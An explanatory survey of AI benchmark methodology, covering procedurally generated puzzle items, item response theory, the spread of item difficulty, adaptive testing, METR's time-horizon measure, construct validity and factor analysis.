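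He was right that the river crossings with six or more pairs were impossible. Models had to score zero on them, so those scores aren't evidence of a collapse. But the impossible puzzles don't explain the failures on smaller ones. The Apple group reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves. The group suggested that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that some models of the time were much better at familiar puzzles than at unfamiliar ones that needed fewer moves.

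A program could have checked whether each crossing was possible in well under a second, since twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, allow only 8,192 arrangements. Hazra and colleagues ran a conventional solver on every 3-SAT formula before giving it to a language model, and accepted "no solution" as the right answer when it was true. If that answer is allowed, an impossible crossing becomes a fair item, though it tests something slightly different.

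Word problems are harder to check, because no solver can determine whether a sentence makes sense. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten samples from each template by hand. After testing all the models, they also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This second check relies on having models that can solve the items, so it can't distinguish faulty items from difficult ones on a benchmark that is too hard for every current system.

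### Imitating a hand-made set

Random 3-SAT formulas and the letter series of the C-test are generated from a definition, so they didn't have to resemble an earlier collection. Each letter series also has a computed difficulty. Moffitt's generator, ARC-GEN, is instead meant to produce more items like those in the original ARC training set, whose designer made the grids by hand over several months.

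One ARC puzzle shows three pink rectangles, some of them hollow, on a light blue 15-by-15 grid. The solver has to draw a green border round each rectangle and colour the holes yellow. An earlier generator, RE-ARC, varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. ARC-GEN keeps to three pink rectangles on a 15-by-15 grid by default. A generator can also be too narrow. If its programmer left out the hollow rectangles, a solver that never fills holes would pass.

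These choices matter to anyone who reuses a solution. Another project, BARC, wrote generators and solving programs for 27 per cent of the puzzles. On examples from RE-ARC, its programs had a success rate of only 3.7 per cent, while on ARC-GEN's examples they succeeded every time. The programs had not become worse. RE-ARC had widened the task space under the same puzzle names, and the programs relied on regularities that it had removed. (Some generators were simply wrong: Moffitt reports that nearly a third of BARC's produced incorrect results.)

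Moffitt found settings by hand that make ARC-GEN reproduce every grid in the original tasks, which proves that the hand-made items lie within the generator's M. This can't prove that p is right. Three to five examples are far too few to estimate how often their designer would have drawn a hollow rectangle, so the weights in ARC-GEN are Moffitt's careful guesses.

Imitating the original items is the right approach when the claim is about the existing benchmark. The Google contest needed programs that solved the original puzzles, so it would have been unfair to reject one for failing on a grid size that those puzzles never used. Someone who wants to know whether a system understands the concept of a border has less reason to imitate one person's puzzles and would learn more from RE-ARC's wider range. An evaluator could also run both, since a system that does well on ARC-GEN and badly on RE-ARC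 has probably learned incidental patterns in the original set along with its rules.

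## Difficulty and the spread of items along it

A random 3-SAT formula can be easy for one solver and hard for another, so a designer who wants a benchmark to range from easy to hard items has to define difficulty. Evaluators either measure difficulty by how a group of test-takers performs on each item or compute it from the item itself.

### Difficulty from test-takers and difficulty from the item

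Hernández-Orallo calls a definition of difficulty population-based if it counts an item as harder when a chosen group gets a lower average result on it. If nine of twelve models solve question A and only three solve question B, then B is harder for those twelve. A might be harder for another group. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people but trivial for a pocket calculator.

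Difficulty can be computed without test-takers, as in the C-test. Each of its letter series has a complexity, k, which the designers computed using a variant of a measure that adds the length of a program producing the series to the logarithm of the program's running time. The series a, d, g, j has a k of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a k of 12. It alternates between two patterns, with a, z, y, x running backwards through the alphabet and a, c, e skipping every other letter, so the next letter is g. In early trials, people's results were related to k.

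Few benchmark items are simple enough for their difficulty to be predicted from their text. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 models, then tried to predict those difficulties from the text. Nine features, such as rare words and long chains of reasoning, explained 3.3 per cent of the variation in difficulty among questions held back for checking. A small language model's representation of each question and its answer options explained 12.7 per cent. Paquin and Jain treat that as roughly the limit for any method that uses only the text, but a stronger model might well do better. For now, anyone who wants difficulties for ordinary questions has to estimate them from test-takers' answers.

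### The curves of item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is the standard way to turn a group's answers into difficulties. It comes from educational testing, and its simplest version has one parameter per item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. θ may or may not correspond to anything real inside an AI system. When θ equals b, the chance of a right answer is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when θ is one unit above b and 88 per cent at two units above.

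The three-parameter version allows for guessing and for items that separate weak and strong test-takers more sharply than others:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right. The discrimination, a, controls how steeply the curve rises. Hernández-Orallo plots an item with a discrimination of 1.5, a difficulty of 3 and a guessing parameter of 0.1. For a system with an ability of zero, the exponent is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and e^4.5 is about 90. The chance of success is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 / 91, or about 0.11, nearly all of it from guessing.

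| Ability | One parameter, difficulty 3 | Three parameters, as above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Nobody can observe ability θ or difficulty b directly, so a program searches for the values that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention.

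If every system attempts every item equally often, the one-parameter curve puts the items in the same order as their failure rates do, but spaces them differently. Suppose a system solves three items 50, 27 and 12 per cent of the time. Their pass rates are 23 and 15 points apart, but their difficulties are evenly spaced, one unit apart. This spacing matters when judging how well a benchmark covers the range from easy to hard.

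### A score as an average over difficulties

Suppose one model beats another only on hard questions. A benchmark made up mostly of easy questions will show a near tie. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out how far such effects can go. They give every item a difficulty z between 0 and 1, where 0 is the easiest item in the benchmark and 1 the hardest. If s(z) is a model's expected result on items of difficulty z, its score on n items is

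Score = (1/n) × Σ s(z_i).

Each item has a weight of 1/n, so the weight on any stretch of the difficulty axis depends on how many items happen to fall there. An evaluator may want different weights. To measure the mismatch, Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the items' weight would have to move along the axis to match the target. If the target is an even spread and the items run from easiest to hardest, the formula is

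Mismatch = (1/n) × Σ |z_i − (i − ½)/n|.

Five evenly spread items would sit at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the actual items sit at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, they are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mismatch is the average of these, 0.22.

Sun and colleagues prove that this distance limits how much the benchmark can distort the difference between two models' scores:

|difference on the benchmark − difference under the target| ≤ L × mismatch.

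L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the axis. Suppose the lead grows steadily from zero on the easiest items to 20 points on the hardest, so L is 0.2. With a mismatch of 0.22, the distortion can't exceed 4.4 points. The lead would average 10 points under an even spread and 6.4 points on the five items, a distortion of 3.6 points. If the lead under the target distribution is larger than the limit on the distortion, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

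A benchmark can also have no items in some range of difficulty. If training improves a model only within a range that falls inside the largest gap between neighbouring items, the model's score on every existing item stays the same. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no statistical test can reliably detect such an improvement, however often the evaluator repeats the benchmark. If the improved range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeats will reveal the change.

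This worst case requires the improvement to stop abruptly before it reaches the items on either side. That can't happen under the one-parameter IRT model, because higher ability raises the chance of success on every item. Suppose a benchmark spans eight units of difficulty and its largest gap covers 0.179 of that range, or about 1.4 units. For a model in the middle of the gap, the nearest items are about 88 per cent as sensitive to a small change in ability as an item of ideal difficulty. A gap would therefore hardly hide a general improvement, though it could hide a narrow new skill.

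### The spread of items in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agent tasks. They wanted to measure how hard the items were for language models, so they did not use human labels such as the five levels that come with the MATH problems. For most benchmarks, they gave every item to the same 12 models several times and fitted the one-parameter curve, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. For agent tasks, they used results that others had collected from larger sets of models.

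Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
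| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

A large benchmark doesn't necessarily spread its items evenly along the difficulty axis. ScienceQA has the most items and also the largest mismatch. AIME 2024 spreads its 30 problems fairly evenly overall, but five gaps cover half of the axis. These gaps are a concern because developers often use the test to follow a model's progress during training. HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, does badly on both measures.

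The mismatch figures are fairly precise, with standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.020. The gaps are less certain, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041, because each depends on the positions of just two items. A benchmark such as AIME 2026, with a largest gap of 0.119, could easily belong below the 0.10 line. But in most of the benchmarks, the largest gap was almost certainly bigger than it would be if the same number of items had fallen at random along the axis.

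To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues gave a language model existing items from either side of a gap and had it rewrite them to a target difficulty halfway between. The original 12 models then attempted each new version to place it on the difficulty scale, and the search continued from the versions closest to the target. Human experts checked the final items. On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the total length of the three largest gaps by 33 per cent on average, close to the 35 per cent that perfectly placed items would achieve. Because the new items are variants of old ones, they may not cover any more of mathematics.

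### Whether an even spread is the right default

Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread only as a default for evaluators who don't know which difficulties matter, and they support it with another theorem. If an evaluator does know, those difficulties should determine the weights.

Suppose one model leads another by five points on average over the whole difficulty axis, but we don't know where the lead is concentrated. If we weight the axis unevenly, the lead might be mostly where the weight is lowest, and we would measure less than five points. Only uniform weights guarantee that we measure the full five points wherever the lead is.

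The proof is sound, but it starts from the "average over the whole axis", which already assumes uniform weighting by treating equal lengths of the axis as equally important. If we stretch one part of the axis and compress another, the same theorem gives different weights for the same items.

The answers don't determine the distances between item difficulties. Suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. We can replace every ability θ with A = e^θ and every difficulty b with B = e^b. The chance of success becomes A / (A + B), which gives the same prediction for every system on every item, but the five difficulties are now 0.14, 0.37, 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

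| Scale | Positions after rescaling to 0–1 | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| e^b | 0, 0.03, 0.12, 0.36, 1 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The items are almost perfectly spread on one scale but badly bunched at the easy end of the other, with a mismatch well over the 0.10 threshold. Further testing could not show which scale is right, because both fit any set of answers equally well.

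The positions also depend on the panel of models. Sun and colleagues used models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, including some that are several generations old. They refitted the difficulties with each model left out in turn, and for every benchmark the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the old ones. This is good evidence that no single model determines the result, but it doesn't show what would happen with a panel of only today's strongest models. Those models would solve almost everything in an older benchmark, so their answers would give little information about how its items differ in difficulty. Items that every model fails present the same problem, because if all 12 models fail two items, their answers can't show which is harder.

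Rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 also hides how hard the items are. The hardest item always sits at 1, even if every current model can solve it. A benchmark of only trivial sums could therefore have a perfectly even spread on this measure and still be useless for comparing frontier models.

Under the one-parameter curve used to estimate the difficulties, the more able model has the better chance on every item, so no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. If shifting weight from easy items to hard ones reverses a ranking, the curve fails to describe at least one of the models.

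Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread of difficulty more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with a ranking based on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random raised it only to 0.895. Minerva-Math alone accounted for about 60 per cent of the gain, and three benchmarks showed none. An even spread therefore seems to be a useful check on a lopsided benchmark, but these results only weakly support making it a general standard.

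### Adaptive testing

When a benchmark is too easy for the models tested, their scores bunch together near the top. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give the example of Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, which scored 91.3 and 90.4 per cent on the science test GPQA but were more than 20 points apart on a harder successor. An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each item based on the system's earlier answers. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo reported that none of the AI benchmarks he surveyed was adaptive, although psychologists had used adaptive tests for decades.

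An item is most useful for locating a system on the scale when the system has about an even chance of solving it. Under the one-parameter curve, an item provides information equal to p × (1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.3, an evaluator needs about 45 items that the system solves half the time, 124 that it solves 90 per cent of the time, or more than 1,100 that it solves 99 per cent of the time.

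Before an adaptive test, a reference group of models has to attempt a large pool of items so that the evaluator can estimate each item's difficulty, which then stays fixed. The new system starts with an item of middling difficulty. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the system's ability and picks the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough or the budget runs out.

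Suppose that, before the test, abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system solves a first item of difficulty 0, so the estimate of its ability rises to 0.40. It then solves an item of difficulty 0.40, and the estimate rises to 0.74. It fails the next item, of difficulty 0.74, and the estimate falls to 0.45. None of the three items was much too easy or much too hard for the system, but the standard error has fallen only from 1 to 0.76, so the test continues.

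Two systems from 2025, Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS, apply this method to language models. According to Wang and colleagues, Fluid Benchmarking estimated item difficulties from the answers of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and needed only a fiftieth as many items on MMLU. Both systems select items from an existing pool, so they work well only if the pool has enough items of the right difficulty. If a model can solve every item in the pool, the estimate of its ability will still be poor.

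Wang and colleagues' system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, makes new items when the old ones run out. It has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions under constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user. Nine reference models attempted each item in the initial pool 40 times, and an item stays in the pool only if at least one of those models passed it on 20 to 80 per cent of its attempts. A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test on this pool.

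If the new model is outside the pool's range, a search program builds harder or easier items. The program starts with a basic request and adds complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection from the user. It tries each resulting item on the model and gives the item a reward of 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the model's pass rate, so the reward is highest when the model passes half the time. The program uses the combinations that come close to this level to guide its next attempts. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, and their results place those items on the original scale.

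That last step becomes unreliable when the new model is far ahead of the reference group. If an item suits a model three units above the best reference model, that reference model should pass about 5 per cent of the time, or twice in 40 attempts. At five units above, it would pass less than 1 per cent of the time and would probably fail all 40 attempts. The evaluator would then know that the item is very hard for the reference models but not how hard. Adding stronger models to the reference group would help, but the evaluator would have to keep adding them as AI improves.

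Adaptive tests also need a different kind of score. Every system ends up with items it solves about half the time, so a plain average would make a weak model look as good as a strong one. Evaluators have to report the ability estimate, or use it to predict results on a fixed set of items and weight those as they choose. Both results depend on the IRT curve being roughly right. A model that does badly on one topic but well on harder items elsewhere could get a misleading estimate from a short test.

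### Whether one scale is enough for MMLU

All the curves so far place items on a single line from easy to hard. Paquin and Jain tested whether that works for MMLU. They divided the questions as the exam's designers had, into 3,153 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 on other subjects. They then fitted a model in which each system has a separate ability for each group.

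The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, clearly below 1, and the two-ability model predicted held-back answers better than a one-ability model. MMLU therefore doesn't measure exactly one ability. But a system's position on one scale predicts its position on the other very well, and for most purposes a single scale loses little.

Paquin and Jain go further and conclude that the total score mainly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. Their evidence for this is much weaker. Dividing questions into STEM and non-STEM doesn't reliably separate reasoning from recall. As they acknowledge, college biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of memorised knowledge, while formal logic counts as non-STEM. They also compared how the nine text features relate to difficulty in the two groups. After they allowed for questions being grouped by subject, the relationship clearly differed for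 only one feature, the density of named people, places and similar terms. The combined test of all nine features was inconclusive (p = 0.060).

Paquin and Jain found that if a developer takes the top 50 models on the whole exam, 11 of them (22 per cent) would not be in the top 50 on STEM alone. But the STEM ranking comes from fewer questions, so it contains more noise. When Paquin and Jain ranked the models on random sets of the same number of questions, 14.4 per cent of the top 50 changed. With random groups of whole subjects, 22.4 per cent changed. The STEM result is no higher than we would expect from any similar selection of subjects, and they accept that it isn't independent evidence of separate abilities.

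The audit also shows why the guessing parameter matters. At first, stronger models' scores seemed to fall much more than weaker models' when STEM questions required longer reasoning, with a correlation of −0.772 between ability and the effect of longer reasoning. MMLU has four answer options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Weak models were already close to that score and had little room to fall. Simulated answers in which longer reasoning affected all models equally gave an even stronger correlation, −0.899. Once Paquin and Jain included guessing in the response curve, the difference between stronger and weaker models remained but was very small.

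### Human working time as difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses people instead of a panel of models to measure difficulty. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Each AI system then gets a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

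To find this point, METR runs a system on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve much like the one-parameter IRT curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β (beta) controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms make each doubling of task length an equal step in difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. Each AI system has its own β, whereas in IRT the steepness usually belongs to the item.

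Suppose a system has a time horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. It should succeed on 77 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 48 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of just over a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it well would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result substantially.

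An hour of work is easier to understand than a unit of θ, but estimates of a model's time horizon still depend on how the tasks are spread. By early 2026, few tasks in the suite were still hard for the models. Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take people instead of measuring it. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A 12-hour horizon was therefore in a range where the suite had few tasks or none.

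METR had already begun to replace the suite. If human time captured everything that makes a task difficult for AI, new tasks should have changed the estimates only by chance. METR (2026) reported in January that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 had fallen by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's had risen by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones makes progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year.

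METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The models hadn't changed, so either chance or the choice of tasks must explain the revisions. Two tasks that each take a person four hours may not be equally hard for a language model. Evaluators can therefore change the curve by replacing some of the tasks at a given length, even if every human completion time is correct.

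ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR estimates human completion times by averaging only the successful attempts, and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

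If every human time is too short by half, every time horizon is also too short by half, which shifts the trend on a logarithmic scale but leaves the rate of growth the same. An error that differs between short and long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. Their times would then make long tasks look shorter than they are, which could distort the trend as well as the individual estimates.

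METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the steady exponential gains are on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding. A time horizon measured on such tasks is good evidence about that kind of work, but a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours.

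The update also included tasks that call for more judgment, and models did worse on some of them. In one, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, so models get more practice on those tasks. So a checkable task and an open-ended one can take a person the same time but differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

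Automatic checking can also miss faults that a person would notice. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. A program might pass every test and still be too badly organised to use.

Some critics think the gap between checkable tasks and ordinary work undermines METR's whole chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate from the chart and found that they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. He used a separate index of AI capability to extrapolate, so his figures aren't METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks came from a different distribution. His comparison is a good reason not to use METR's hours to predict how long an AI system can work unaided in an office, but it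 doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

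## From performance on tasks to an ability

A 12-hour time horizon describes how a system does on METR's tasks. People who quote the figure usually want to say something about the system itself, such as how good it is at programming. That is a claim about an ability, which evaluators cannot observe directly and have to infer from the system's answers to particular items.

### What a task requires

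Hernández-Orallo describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, unobserved attributes that researchers have to define before measuring them. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability, but someone with excellent spatial ability may still fail a driving test because they don't know the rules of the road.

It is hard to infer a system's abilities from its score on a task that needs several of them. Suppose a system solves a driving problem only if it gets both the spatial part and the rules part right, and success on one part is independent of success on the other. System E gets the spatial part right 90 per cent of the time and the rules part 40 per cent of the time, so it solves 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of the problems. System F gets each part right 60 per cent of the time, so it also solves 36 per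 cent. On a new task that needs only spatial ability, E would score 90 per cent and F would score 60 per cent.

If a task can be passed only by using spatial ability, passing it is better evidence that a system has the ability than failing it is that the system lacks it. Driving a fixed route doesn't meet this condition, because a vehicle can complete the route with almost no spatial ability by following a cable buried in the road.

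The same problem affects decisions about real systems. The language model GPT-4o scored 85.7 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Position* whether that score makes it ready for real patients. They want evaluators to estimate the abilities behind the score, such as diagnosing common diseases or combining a patient's history with their symptoms.

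A single result can mislead, since a system that has an ability may fail because of a confusing answer format, and one that lacks it may succeed because it has memorised the answer. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, therefore count something as an ability only if the system succeeds reliably, across varied conditions, and not by coincidence. A robot that can navigate, for example, should still find its way when the lighting changes or somebody moves the furniture, and showing that it can do so takes a battery of tasks.

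Hernández-Orallo recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and general ones on their abilities, because nobody can list in advance everything that a household robot or a personal assistant will have to do. Meertens and colleagues object that many specialised systems also work in changing surroundings. Their objection holds for a delivery robot, but a scanner that reads one kind of barcode on a conveyor belt probably needs to be tested only on its task.

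Even a competition named after an ability can leave part of that ability untested. Hernández-Orallo points out that the programs in AI planning competitions never have to determine whether a problem calls for planning, because researchers have already made that decision.

### An ability as a score on a class of tasks

One way to define an ability is to specify the tasks that call for it. Psychologists call such a class of tasks a behaviour domain, and the ability is the average score a system would get over the whole domain. In the notation used so far, arithmetic ability is Φ(π, M, p), where M contains all the arithmetic problems in the domain.

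Hernández-Orallo takes this view in universal psychometrics, a framework for measuring people, animals, machines and groups of any of these. Merging two classes of tasks gives a broader class, and so a broader ability. The broadest ability is general intelligence, which covers every scored task that a computer could present. The difference between a task and an ability is then a matter of degree.

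To measure an ability defined this way, an evaluator needs a clear domain, a set of weights and a representative sample of items. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the system works inside, which is a great advantage with systems that nobody fully understands.

However, the definition doesn't limit what counts as an ability. Anagrams and tide tables together form a class of tasks, and every system has an average score on it, but few people would call that score an ability. The score on a merged class also depends on the weight given to each kind of task.

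A domain score can't explain the performance it summarises. If arithmetic ability is just the average score on arithmetic problems, it is circular to say that a system solves them because of its arithmetic ability. Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom discuss this circularity in *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013). They suggest, among other things, starting with a domain of items that go together and then investigating whether a common cause explains why they do. Without such a cause, a high score in the domain is no reason to expect success on other tasks.

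### An ability as a cause of performance

In Borsboom's own account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature is real and changes in it make the liquid rise or fall. If spatial ability is a real cause of success at navigation, packing and reading maps, we can expect it to help with a new task that also depends on it.

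The evidence this requires is much harder to get. Ideally, researchers would find the part of a model that handles spatial problems, weaken it, and show that performance falls on spatial tasks but not on others. Freiesleben (2026) finds in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that research on the insides of language models has mostly identified narrow mechanisms, such as those for addition or for specific locations like Paris and the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for reasoning as a whole.

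On Borsboom's account, a reasoning benchmark measures nothing if no such attribute exists, however useful its scores are. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, since people use words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what models do. A defender of the causal account who replied that an ability is just a pattern of behaviour would be giving up the causal claim, because success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another.

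Differences in scores may also have a cause other than the ability the benchmark is named after. Suppose one model beats another on ten reasoning tests because its developer trained it for longer. The extra training caused all ten differences, but it would be a mistake to call the amount of training "reasoning ability".

Many evaluators collect evidence about performance in a domain and then draw conclusions about its cause. Zhuang and colleagues recommend item response theory as a way to uncover latent traits, but the software will estimate an ability from almost any table of right and wrong answers, even if no single trait produced them. They explain that an estimate of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the reference group. This locates a model relative to other models, but doesn't show that they all share an attribute called medical ability.

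A domain score is enough for a company that wants to know how a system will handle more of the same requests. Predicting performance on unfamiliar work requires evidence that a common cause explains performance both inside and outside the domain, or at least a record of successful predictions on tasks outside it.

### Construct validity and networks of relations

A driving test can be checked against accident records, but no single outcome shows how well someone reasons, and there is no agreed list of all reasoning tasks. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct, such as reasoning ability.

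Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by its place in a nomological network, a theory of how it relates to other constructs and to what researchers can observe. Each relation is a prediction about test scores. If the predictions hold, they support both the test and the theory.

Freiesleben argues that anyone who claims to measure a language model's capability, such as reasoning, should build a network of this kind before building the benchmark. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning includes continuing sequences, working through logical arguments and planning. In his example, reasoning should be positively related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence.

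The researcher then builds a benchmark for each narrow task. A benchmark for continuing sequences needs items that represent the whole task, so it might include both "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13" and "Monday, Wednesday, Friday". Psychologists call this content validity. Two independently built sequence benchmarks should also rank models similarly, which is concurrent validity. If a company wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores have to predict how well models fill them in, which is criterion validity.

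The researcher takes a weighted average of scores on these benchmarks as the reasoning score and compares it with scores for the other constructs across many models. The researcher uses convergent analysis to check that the reasoning score rises with the working memory score, and discriminant analysis to check that it is unrelated to the emotional intelligence score.

Suppose a model does very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either benchmark may be poor, or the two abilities may be less closely related in language models than in people. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the field has little experience in designing them. That is reasonable, but if researchers revise a benchmark after every mismatch until the results fit the theory, they haven't tested the theory. They should say in advance which results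 would lead them to change it.

Freiesleben prefers this approach to the causal account because it doesn't require proof that reasoning exists inside a model. He also prefers it to the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, which concerns whether evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score but is less useful for defining the construct. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a place in a network that identifies them uniquely. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because people can't take hundreds of tests, whereas a language model can. More tests would produce more correlations, but researchers would still need a theory that predicts those correlations.

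### Factor analysis

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, contributed to all of them. Factor analysis is the family of methods that grew out of this idea. Its simplest version treats each score as

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on the factor. If we put all scores on a common scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is 64 per cent for the first test.

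A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If one factor isn't enough, the researcher can add more, perhaps one for verbal tests and another for spatial tests. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests depend on which factors, then checks how well that structure fits the data.

Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one general factor. Their correlations are:

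| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

Spearman took patterns like this as evidence for g. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise without g. He used dice to generate artificial test scores with overlapping ingredients, none of which was common to every test, and the scores still had the same pattern.

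Thomson later imagined the mind as a large number of small, independent elements, with each test drawing on a random selection of them. A person's score is the sum of the strengths of the elements that the test uses. If there are N elements, and two tests use shares p and q of them, the tests have about pqN elements in common. Their correlation is

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √p × √q.

This is a product of two numbers, as in the one-factor model, with √p and √q in place of the loadings. If the four tests use 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent of the elements, we get exactly the correlations in the table. No statistical method can determine from those correlations whether the tests share one cause or thousands of small ones, and testing more people wouldn't help.

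Thomson's argument applies to AI benchmarks, although it didn't disprove g. Nearly every test for language models requires reading the question, knowing common facts and answering in the right format. These overlapping demands would make scores rise together even if models had no single general ability. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 between science and non-science ability on MMLU, which is therefore compatible with either a general ability or overlapping demands.

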